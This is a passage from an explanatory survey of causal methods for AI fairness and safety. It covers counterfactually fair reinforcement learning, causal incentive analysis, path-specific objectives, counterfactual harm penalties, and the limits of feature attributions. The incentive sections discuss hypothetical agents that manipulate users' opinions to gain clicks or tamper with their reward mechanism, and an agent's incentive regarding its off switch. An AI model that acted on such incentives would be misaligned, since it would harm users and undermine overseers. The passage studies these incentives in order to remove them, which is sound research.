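The policy that used the attribute tended to favour younger, better-educated, male and non-Hispanic patients. Most of the improvement came from leaving the attribute out. The repair reduced unfairness by a further 1 to 5 percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs. The largest reduction was for ethnicity, as one would expect if Hispanic patients under-report pain.

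Wang and colleagues conclude that the repair made access to counsellors much fairer without a significant loss of benefit. The returns are weak evidence that little benefit was lost, because even choosing calls at random lowers the return by only about 1%, so almost any policy would show only a small loss. The test set also had only about 41 patients, and the unfairness figures rely on a fitted model to estimate what each patient would have reported as a member of another group.

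### Distribution mapping

The repair assumes additive noise, meaning that a person's noise adds the same amount to their state whatever their group. Suppose instead that incomes in group 1 are 6 + 2U, so they are more spread out as well as higher. The refused applicant would then have earned 7 as a member of group 1, but the repair would still estimate 6.5.

The distribution-mapping method of Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) avoids this error by matching ranks. If 60% of group 0 earn less than the applicant, the program finds the income that 60% of group 1 earn less than, which is 7. At later times, it ranks the person among members of their own group who had the same previous state and action. It then finds the same rank among members of the other group who had the twin's previous state and the same action. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

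This works if each feature of the state depends on a single noise variable and always rises with it, as with additive noise. The assumption is plausible when the noise is a patient's actual pain and the state is the pain they report. It fails if a trait raises incomes in one group and lowers them in the other, because the twin of someone near the top of one group would then be near the bottom of the other.

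In a simulation with non-additive noise and 500 people, the new method's unfairness was about 0.04. The additive method was less fair and earned less reward, and its results varied a lot from run to run. In an environment with 20 state features, the two methods were about equally fair, even though the noise was again non-additive. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately violated the new method's assumptions, its unfairness levelled off at about 0.1 or less in some environments and rose mildly in others.

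They also tested it on the real PowerED records and, separately, on simulated patients from a model fitted to those records. The true counterfactuals are known for the simulated patients.

| Attribute | Real records: left out | Real records: additive repair | Real records: mapping | Simulated patients: left out | Simulated patients: additive repair | Simulated patients: mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
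| Education | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
| Sex | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| Age | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.140 | 0.113 |

On the real records, mapping looks fairest for ethnicity, at 0.10 against 0.17 or more for the alternatives, but these figures use the method's own estimates of the counterfactuals, which may favour it. With simulated patients, mapping was slightly less fair for ethnicity than leaving the attribute out, and two simpler methods that ignore the order of events were fairer still, at 0.064 and 0.053. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ethnicity may cause too little unfairness in the simulation for the gain from mapping to outweigh the estimation errors. This explanation is reasonable but awkward, because the method's main motivating example is the under-reporting of pain by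 Hispanic patients. For education, sex and age, mapping was the fairest of the non-random methods in the simulation.

The loss in performance is also clearer with the simulated patients. Mapping lost about 7% of the gain over random choice achieved by the policy that uses the attribute when the attribute was sex, 14% for education, 22% for age and 30% for ethnicity. On the real records, mapping's returns were 0.06 to 0.21 below those of the policy that left the attribute out, differences smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.5 or more.

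Simpler methods can be the better choice when there is little unfairness to remove. Zhang and colleagues also used records from a trial with 1,565 US medical interns, which randomised each week whether an intern got a phone notification meant to improve mental well-being. With sex as the sensitive attribute, unfairness in the real records was 0.07 with the attribute left out, 0.05 with the additive repair and 0.06 with mapping. With simulated interns, it was 0.015 with the additive repair and 0.039 with mapping.

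In the simulations where group membership shared no cause with people's states, mapping also came closest to demographic parity among the non-random methods. When there is no spurious effect, a policy that is fair from the first decision also gives both groups equal rates, as the averaging rule does for the two groups of borrowers.

### PyCFRL

*PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library for the additive repair and describes the library as the first for counterfactual fairness in reinforcement learning. The library reads records from a table, repairs them, trains a policy and estimates the policy's return and unfairness. Users can also test their own policies. Every person's record must have the same number of time steps, and the library doesn't yet include distribution mapping, whose code is available separately.

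Its worked example uses synthetic records of 500 people over ten steps:

| Policy | Return | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −1.444 | 0 |
| Attribute used | 8.606 | 0.407 |
| Attribute left out | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Repaired | 7.358 | 0.042 |

Leaving out the attribute made the policy slightly less fair than using it, whereas in PowerED leaving it out removed most of the unfairness. The repair reduced unfairness by about 90% but lost about 12% of the gain over random choice that the policy using the attribute had achieved.

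## The case for causal safety constraints

A lending agent can be counterfactually fair and still ruin its borrowers financially, because counterfactual fairness only requires that it would have treated each borrower the same way if their protected attributes, such as race or sex, had been different. To prevent this harm, a designer also has to limit what the agent may do to anyone.

The usual tool is a constrained Markov decision process. At every step the agent incurs a cost C as well as earning a reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return that also satisfies

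E[C0 + γC1 + γ²C2 + …] ≤ d,

where the designer chooses the cap d. A lender could set the cost at 1 for each default and cap the expected number of defaults. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjust the multiple until the policy respects the cap. This needs records of costs and rewards, but no causal graph for anyone to dispute.

A cap on expected cost does not depend on how the agent achieved a result. A recommendation system can get clicks by finding posts that a user likes or by changing what the user likes. To penalise changing the user's likes, the system's designers would have to assign a cost to each opinion a user might come to hold, which few people would trust them to do.

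A cap on expected deaths can also fail to distinguish treatments that kill patients from treatments that fail to save them. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 20% of patients die, so any cap on expected deaths allows both or neither. But only treatment 2 kills patients who would have recovered without it.

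Causal constraints try to fill both gaps, by limiting the means an agent has reason to use or the harm it does to individuals.

### Response incentives and unfairness

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study an agent's reasons for acting. These are causal graphs with extra nodes for the agent's decision and its utility, which is what the designer scores the agent on. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes. The results cover diagrams with one decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy.

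A variable has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least one case. Designers want a response incentive for a shutdown button, but usually not for a person's race.

Everitt and colleagues prove that two steps show whether a diagram allows a response incentive:

1. Delete the arrow into the decision from every useless observation. An observation is useless if it carries no further information about the utility once the decision and the other observations are known.
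2. Look for a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision in what remains.

The incentive can arise only if the diagram contains such a chain. If it does, some equations that fit the diagram produce the incentive, but the real equations may not be among them.

In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and scores the predictor on accuracy. Race affects which school a person attends, and the school affects the grade. Gender affects neither the school nor the grade. The first step deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction but leaves the path from race through school to the prediction. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though gender is an input to the predictor and race is not.

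This leads to a theorem that connects the safety and fairness uses of causal models. All optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. The same test can therefore check whether an agent has reason to respond to its off switch and whether its objective rewards unfairness. For the lending agent, group affects income, which affects the decision, and the incentive exists if only loans at incomes of 5 or more make money.

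Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but others may not be. Even if using gender doesn't improve a predictor's performance, the predictor could still use it to choose between two equally good predictions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the predictor's access to high school, which breaks the chain from race. In their diagram, this leaves the predictor with only gender, which gives no information about grades, so it can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. The averaging rule for loans loses less information, because the average of an applicant's income and the twin's still reveals U. Removing the school also makes race useful to the predictor, so unfairness would return if some other input revealed race.

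### Incentives to control

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way for it to gain utility. In the formal definition, the agent makes its optimal decision, but the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. The incentive exists if, for all optimal policies, this substitution changes the expected utility:

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

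A diagram allows the incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

In Everitt and colleagues' content-recommendation example, an agent chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The agent may therefore have reason to manipulate those opinions, for example by stirring up strong emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. The opinions the user held before seeing the posts also affect clicks, but the agent can't change them, so it has no control incentive on them.

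An example with invented numbers illustrates how large such an incentive can be. The agent shows two posts, and the first can be either neutral or polarising.

| First post | Chance of a click on it | Chance of a click on the second post | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with opinions as after the neutral post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

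The polarising post is the better choice only because it changes the user's opinions. If the agent showed it but the user's opinions stayed as they would have been after the neutral post, expected clicks would fall from 1.3 to 1.0. The agent therefore has a control incentive on opinions.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The agent then gains nothing by changing the user's preferences, but it is still rewarded for finding posts the user already likes. The predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

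The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and its arrows have to be right. Everitt and colleagues argue that getting the arrows right is less of a problem here than elsewhere, since many of them follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. The arrow from clicks to reward does, but the one from posts to opinions doesn't. The theorems also concern optimal policies, so they don't establish that a trained agent has the same incentives.

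### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this remedy into a general method. They divide the agent's surroundings into ordinary parts and "delicate" parts, such as political opinions, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage deliberately. Sometimes nobody can say which values of a delicate part are better. In other cases the law forbids aiming at a value, as with the market price of an asset, or the delicate part is the reward mechanism, which an agent could tamper with to escape punishment.

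The method removes the agent's incentive to control the delicate part by computing the reward with one causal path cut:

1. Choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would develop after it.
2. For each action the agent might take, compute the return with the delicate part replaced by that estimate.
3. Train the agent to maximise the result.

The agent chooses the action a that maximises the return when the delicate part Z is set to Z_ā, the value it would have had under the default action ā. The last column of the table above shows these returns with the neutral post as the default. The agent now prefers the neutral post by 1.1 to 1.0.

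Designers can make the estimate in three ways. The most principled is to simulate a policy they trust. They can also write a rule for how opinions change on their own, or freeze opinions at their present value, as Everitt and colleagues' model of original preferences does. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Suppose a person stands on the short path to a melting ice cream. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path 10, but the short path works only if the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets the reward of 10. The path-specific agent computes its rewards as though the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short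 path. It doesn't use the person's position as a means to reward, and unlike an agent penalized for every change it makes, it doesn't try to keep that position constant.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more active. The training procedure repeatedly replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary, since earning loyalty through good service is acceptable.

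All three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Suppose the polarising post in the table had a 0.55 chance of a click instead of 0.4. With the path cut, its total would be 1.15, higher than the neutral post's 1.1. The agent would show the polarising post for the clicks on the post itself, and the user's opinions would still shift. Farquhar and colleagues think political opinions may be fairly stable because such opinions already withstand pressure from many sides, but the researchers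 have no way to prove stability in general.

Over more than one time step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific reward. A post may affect a user's loyalty, which then affects both clicks and opinions. The calculation uses the user's loyalty after the actual post to work out the clicks, and the loyalty they would have had after the default post to work out the opinions. Nobody can observe the same user after both posts. A simulator can replay the user with the same random noise, but a company with real users would have to add assumptions.

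### Counterfactual harm

Removing a bad incentive does nothing for a patient who dies from a treatment chosen in good faith. Richens and colleagues constrain the harm itself. They compare a person's actual outcome with the outcome they would have had under a default action ā, such as no treatment. For an action a taken in circumstances x with outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

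where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced and U is the person's utility. The maximum with zero means that only cases in which the default would have been better count. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped.

Applied to the two treatments, with survival worth 1 and death 0, the definition gives:

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
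|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |

In both columns, benefit minus harm is 30, which is how many more people recover than the 50 who would have done so untreated. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general: an action's advantage over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. They make it more cautious by changing the objective to

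U − λh,

so that it accepts another unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

The figure of 10 deaths assumes that treatment 2 kills the same share of patients who would have recovered without treatment as of those who would have died. A trial comparing each treatment with no treatment would find the same death rate for both, and that rate is consistent with either treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 20 patients. Telling which treatment does more harm therefore requires knowing how the treatments work.

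Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, although that trade can only help Alice. With a strong enough penalty, it cancels the investment instead, because it treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. The harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return.

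Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes becomes harmful after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An objective is "harmful" if an agent that optimises it may choose an action even though another would do less harm and have at least as much expected utility. The result holds even if the agent retrains after the change. It applies to a reward minus a fixed multiple of a cost, which many constrained agents learn to maximise. The harm-penalised objective never becomes harmful in this sense.

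This is a good reason not to rely on a penalty tuned in one environment. But the theorem only proves that a bad change exists, and that change may never occur. The comparison also favours the harm-averse agent because that agent is given the correct causal model of the changed world, which is the hardest thing to obtain in practice.

They apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%, because near 19.3 mg harm rises steeply with dose while the average effect barely changes. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumption that a patient's random terms are the same at every dose, which trial averages alone can't confirm.

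### A rival definition of harm

Under Richens and colleagues' definition, whether refusing a loan counts as harm depends on the default action. If the default is to refuse, a refusal can never harm anyone. If the default is to lend, the agent harmed the refused applicant, whose next income is 4.5 instead of 5.5.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that an agent can do harm by following the default. For example, a doctor might prescribe the medicine that clinical guidelines recommend, and the patient might have a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if the guidelines are the default, the harm is zero.

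They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

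For the refused applicant, the question becomes whether a person with that income could expect a loan. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a waiter who gets no tip loses out in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a country where people rarely tip. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about when they disagree about harm.

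Beckers and colleagues' definition of a cause also handles cases in which something else would have done the same damage. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing does not count as harm if it is only compared with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, so without the bombing they would have lived. Richens and colleagues' extended definition can also count the bombing as harm by following only some causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it lets the analyst choose the paths that give the desired result.

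The main example is a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Under the definition that compares the outcome with a default action, the car only benefited Bob if the default is doing nothing. Under the rival definition, the car harmed Bob because he could expect to be uninjured, but the harm was not strict. It would be strict if the car could also have alerted Bob and he is right in claiming that he would then have steered to safety.

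Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is impractical to compute except in small models. For instance, it can't handle their drug example, where dose and response vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues expect the models that matter in practice to be small, and they have separately developed a quantitative version. Their definition seems better suited to a court deciding whether a car harmed Bob. A designer who needs a measure of harm to subtract from a reward in millions of training steps will find the definition of Richens and colleagues easier to use, but has to justify the choice of default action.

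### Harm over repeated decisions

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies the idea to agents that act repeatedly. Its opening example has four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two time steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but half of these operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery at the first step and medication at the second gives 18 + 11 = 29, and the harm rate falls to 1/4.

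The harm rate counts only patients who do worse with surgery than with medication, the reference treatment, so halving it by giving up one point out of 30 may be a worse trade than it looks. At the second step, surgery harms two patients and still has the higher total, so at least one of the others must do better with it. That patient is worse off under the safer policy, but this loss doesn't count towards the harm rate.

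For an action a, a reference action a′ and a state x, the harm rate is the probability that a gives a worse outcome than a′ would have:

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x).

The agent's reward becomes Y − β × HR, where Y is the outcome, HR is the harm rate and β sets the size of the penalty. A program estimates the harm rate for every record, subtracts the penalty and passes the adjusted records to a standard learning algorithm. The harm rate compares only the outcomes of the present step, so a treatment that helps this month but damages the patient later does not raise the harm rate, although the damage does lower the return.

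Li and colleagues show that their penalised policy also maximises expected return subject to a cap on expected discounted harm. This is a standard constrained Markov decision process with counterfactual harm as the constrained quantity. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a similar cap for systems that help experts make predictions. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method searches for system settings that stay within it.

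Too large a penalty can lower an agent's return without making it safer. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the return from 1.71 to 0.98, below the 1.55 earned by choosing at random, while average harm stayed at 0.043.

### The correlation nobody can observe

Nobody receives both surgery and medication at the same moment, so data can't show how a person's two outcomes go together. Li and colleagues fill the gap with an assumed correlation ρ between them. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is

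HR = Φ( (r(a′) − r(a)) / √(σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′) ),

where r is the average outcome of each action, σ its standard deviation and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes.

Suppose a is better than a′ by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. Then the square root is √(8 − 8ρ). The last column shows the average advantage of 1 minus a penalty with β = 3.

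| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Harm rate | Advantage after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 13% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 2.83 | 36% | −0.09 |
| −0.9 | 3.90 | 40% | −0.20 |

With a correlation of 0.9, people who do well on one action also do well on the other, so the difference is close to 1 for almost everyone and few people lose. With a negative correlation, people who do well on one action tend to do badly on the other, so many lose. The averages and standard deviations are the same in all three rows, but an agent that considers only the present step would choose a if it assumes a correlation of 0.9 and a′ if it assumes 0.

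Li and colleagues recommend treating ρ as a sensitivity parameter by repeating the analysis over a plausible range of values and checking whether the conclusions hold. This is sensible, but it gives a designer no rule for choosing between policies when the conclusions change with ρ. More data would not determine ρ, because it would only make the averages and standard deviations more precise. Their theorem that the learned policy's harm stays close to the best policy's also requires accurate estimates of the harm rate, and so a correct ρ.

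They applied their own advice to HIV treatment data covering 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months and four drug combinations. Each cell gives the estimated outcome, then the harm rate.

| Policy | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345, 0.383 | 3.345, 0.383 | 3.345, 0.383 |
| Trained without a penalty | 6.063, 0.268 | 6.063, 0.268 | 6.063, 0.268 |
| Penalty β = 3 | 5.324, 0.122 | 5.317, 0.126 | 5.701, 0.130 |
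| Penalty β = 5 | 5.112, 0.081 | 5.085, 0.109 | 5.246, 0.113 |
| Penalty β = 7 | 5.095, 0.065 | 4.901, 0.065 | 5.066, 0.077 |

Every penalised policy had a better outcome and a lower harm rate than the treatments in the records. Compared with training without a penalty, the largest penalty reduced the harm rate by 71% to 76%, but also reduced the outcome by 16% to 19%. Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable, which understates this reduction.

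The table is only weak evidence that the results are robust to the correlation ρ. The policy trained without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 in every column, although by the formula the rate should normally change with ρ. Li and colleagues seem to have varied ρ during training but not when they measured harm. They also tried no negative values. A stronger test would measure each policy's harm at every plausible value of ρ and report the worst result.

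## Can an attribution say what the agent would have done otherwise?

Fairness tests, limits on harm and reruns of an agent all depend on what the agent would have done in a different situation. Many people try to infer this from a feature attribution. For example, if income has a large negative score, they expect a higher income to improve the chance of getting a loan.

The sound and faulty lending agents show why this is risky. Both lend at the baseline income of 5 and refuse the applicant with an income of 4.5, so income gets a score of −1 for each. Yet at an income of 5.5, only the sound agent would lend. The score is correct for both agents, but it can't be used to work out which of them would change its decision.

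### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version in *PNAS*, January 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove that complete and linear attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when used to predict how a model's output changes near an input. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks.

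The proof uses the two properties in this form:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline's output, or minus the average output if the baseline is a whole population.
- Linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Two functions of one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, illustrate the core of the argument.

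| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | x/2 | 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x |
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Slope near the input | 1/2 | −1 |

With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at 1 − 0 = 1 for both functions. For the second function, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 2 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second half to get 0.5, then multiplies by the distance of 2 to get 1. Yet a small increase in x raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

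Suppose someone sees the attribution of 1 and guesses "rises" with probability p. They are right about the first function with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, so averaged over the two functions, the guesser does no better than a coin toss. Knowing the outputs at 0 and 2 doesn't help, because both functions have the same outputs there.

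The result does not depend on these particular functions. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution c, we can construct a function that has both. It behaves as chosen near the input, equals the output minus c at the baseline, and follows a straight line in between. Every kind of local behaviour is therefore compatible with every attribution. For several features, we can construct one such function for each and add them up, because linearity ensures that the other functions don't change a feature's score.

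The argument assumes that the model class contains functions that can change farther from the input without changing near it, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside this neighbourhood. If the baseline is a population, changing the function's outputs for people outside the neighbourhood changes the average output, which has the same effect as changing the output at a single baseline point.

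The same trick works for other common questions, such as whether a model ignores a feature. The function that equals x up to 1 and 2 − x after that has an attribution of 0 at the input 2, even though its slope there is −1. If the function instead stays flat after 1, its attribution is 1, even though small changes near 2 make no difference. An auditor who treats a score of zero as proof that a feature is irrelevant could therefore miss a feature that matters to this applicant, and an applicant who tries to improve the feature with the largest score could gain nothing.

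### How far the theorem reaches

A defender of attributions can answer that this is a worst-case result. The theorem shows that any way of reading the scores fails for some models in the class, but an actual lending policy may not be one of those models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, and a small calculation shows why averaging doesn't remove the difficulty. Divide the stretch between the baseline and the input into n equal pieces, and draw the slope of each piece independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The attribution is proportional to the sum of the slopes, so its sign agrees with the sign of the last slope with probability

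1/2 + arcsin(1/√n)/π.

The attribution's sign is always right with one piece, 75% of the time with two, 60% with ten and 53% with a hundred. An attribution is therefore less informative about nearby behaviour the more the function bends between the baseline and the input, and the attribution doesn't show how much it bends.

An attribution can show more about what the agent would have done otherwise when the model is simpler. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 means a slope of exactly 1/2. If a policy is known never to switch between rising and falling, the sign of the attribution rules out one direction. A bank has this guarantee if it builds its policy so that more income can never hurt an applicant, but the guarantee comes from the policy's design, not from the attribution.

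Plain gradients are not complete, but they correctly describe infinitesimal changes. At x = 2, the two functions in the table have different gradients, 1/2 and −1, as they should. But a gradient doesn't guarantee how a function will respond to a change of any fixed size, however small, because the slope may change just beyond the input.

The theorem covers SHAP with independent sampling. When there is only one feature, independent and conditional sampling are identical, so the table applies to both. The general result is unproved for conditional sampling with several correlated features.

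An attribution still correctly divides the difference between an output and a baseline, as its axioms require. The theorem is a problem for people who use that division to predict what the agent would have done otherwise.

### Querying the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. Two queries are enough for each of the two functions in the table. At inputs of 1.9 and 2.1, the first function returns 0.95 and 1.05, while the second returns 1.1 and 0.9.

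They also tested on eight datasets whether the theorem matters for trained models. The complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing on tasks such as finding which change to a feature would improve an output. Querying the model repeatedly can outperform many of the more elaborate methods, as one would expect, because the queries measure the quantity the task is about. SHAP also evaluates the model many times, but it uses most of those evaluations to compute averages over other people's incomes, from which the refused applicant learns little about an income of 5.5.

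The number of queries needed depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output exceeds some level anywhere in a range of width 2. If the slope is never steeper than 1 and the peak is 0.1 above the level, the output exceeds the level everywhere within 0.1 of the peak. About ten queries, spaced 0.2 apart, will then find a point above the level, unless the peak is right at the edge of the range.

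The faulty lending agent has no such limit on its slope. It lends only at incomes of 5, 6, 7 and so on, so an analyst who tries 5.1, 5.3 and 5.7 would conclude that it never lends. Testing is also difficult when several features matter in combination. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six features takes a million queries, so the analyst has to choose which combinations to test, and an attribution may help with that.

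Like reruns of language-model agents, queries still need a causal model when one change in a person's life would bring others with it.

### Claims from saliency maps, tested on Atari agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) was the first systematic test of this kind on agents. It examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents trained to play Atari video games. Most of these maps are not complete attributions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A separate problem is that the maps score pixels, while the researchers' explanations concern tunnels, enemies and plans.

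Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that relied on saliency maps, found in 11 papers from a set of 90. All 46 took the bright areas to show what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

One of the three shows how a map can lead to a good test. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they added a pellet next to a path the agent had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves.

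Atrey and colleagues turned this into a general procedure. An analyst writes each claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that results. The analyst then makes a change to the game for which the claim predicts a definite outcome. Saliency methods already intervene in a sense, by blurring or masking pixels, but this creates images that the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can edit the underlying state and the game generates the image from it.

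They tested three claims on agents trained with one standard algorithm.

| Claim suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks | Move the bricks, and then also the ball and paddle | The saliency didn't follow the tunnel |
| An Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way round the board | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | Performance fell by different amounts, while saliency hardly changed |
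| An Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or further away | Saliency barely depended on distance |

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. On the original screen, the attribution map highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had a general idea of tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when the bricks were shifted. Instead, it faded when they were shifted left and grew stronger when they were shifted right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

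This is good evidence that the saliency map depended on the tunnel's location. It is weaker evidence that the agent aimed at the tunnel, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at every tunnel and still have uneven maps.

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character. The researchers measured the agent's behaviour over the first 1,000 steps of 50 games for each intervention. Tampering with the score reduced the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early. The maps were therefore correct in highlighting the score, and it is useful to know that the agent had such a strange dependence. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course in every condition. Changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward, so the maps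 couldn't show which interventions would reduce reward the most.

The drop in reward also does not prove that the agent used the score to navigate. In one condition the score started at 3,000 and counted down. The agent had probably never seen this in training, and the unfamiliar digits may have disrupted the network.

For the third claim, Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They report no correlation, but some of their own figures show a weak one. In maps made by blurring, all five enemies were slightly brighter when they were nearer the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies by hand, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one of the five was statistically significant. Someone watching the recordings could have noticed a real pattern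 and still been wrong to think that distance caused it.

None of the claims held up in full, although the score did matter. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools and shouldn't count as explanations by themselves. The study is from 2019 and covers two games and small image-processing networks, so its results are weak evidence of how well newer methods would do on current agents. The procedure applies more widely, since an analyst can use it wherever they can edit the agent's surroundings, but Atrey and colleagues warn that it would work poorly for repeated interventions on agents with memory.

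### Making attributions causal

Some researchers have tried to repair attributions by building causal reasoning into them. They start with how a method fills in missing features.

Suppose a bank gives a gold card to everyone with an income of at least 5, and the lending agent can see whether an applicant has one. The policy still uses only income. The refused applicant has an income of 4.5 and no card.

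Under conditional sampling, learning first that the applicant has no card lowers the chance of a loan from 0.5 to 0, because everyone without a card has an income below 5. If income is already known, learning about the card changes nothing. The card's Shapley value is therefore (−0.5 + 0)/2 = −0.25, the same as income's, even though the policy never uses the card.

If we instead intervene by taking the card away, nobody's income changes and the chance of a loan stays at 0.5, so the card gets an attribution of 0 and income gets the full −0.5.

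*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a more abstract version of the same example, with two binary features that always match and a model whose output depends only on the first. The paper uses it to argue for independent sampling, which intervenes only on the model's inputs and assumes only that these cause the output.

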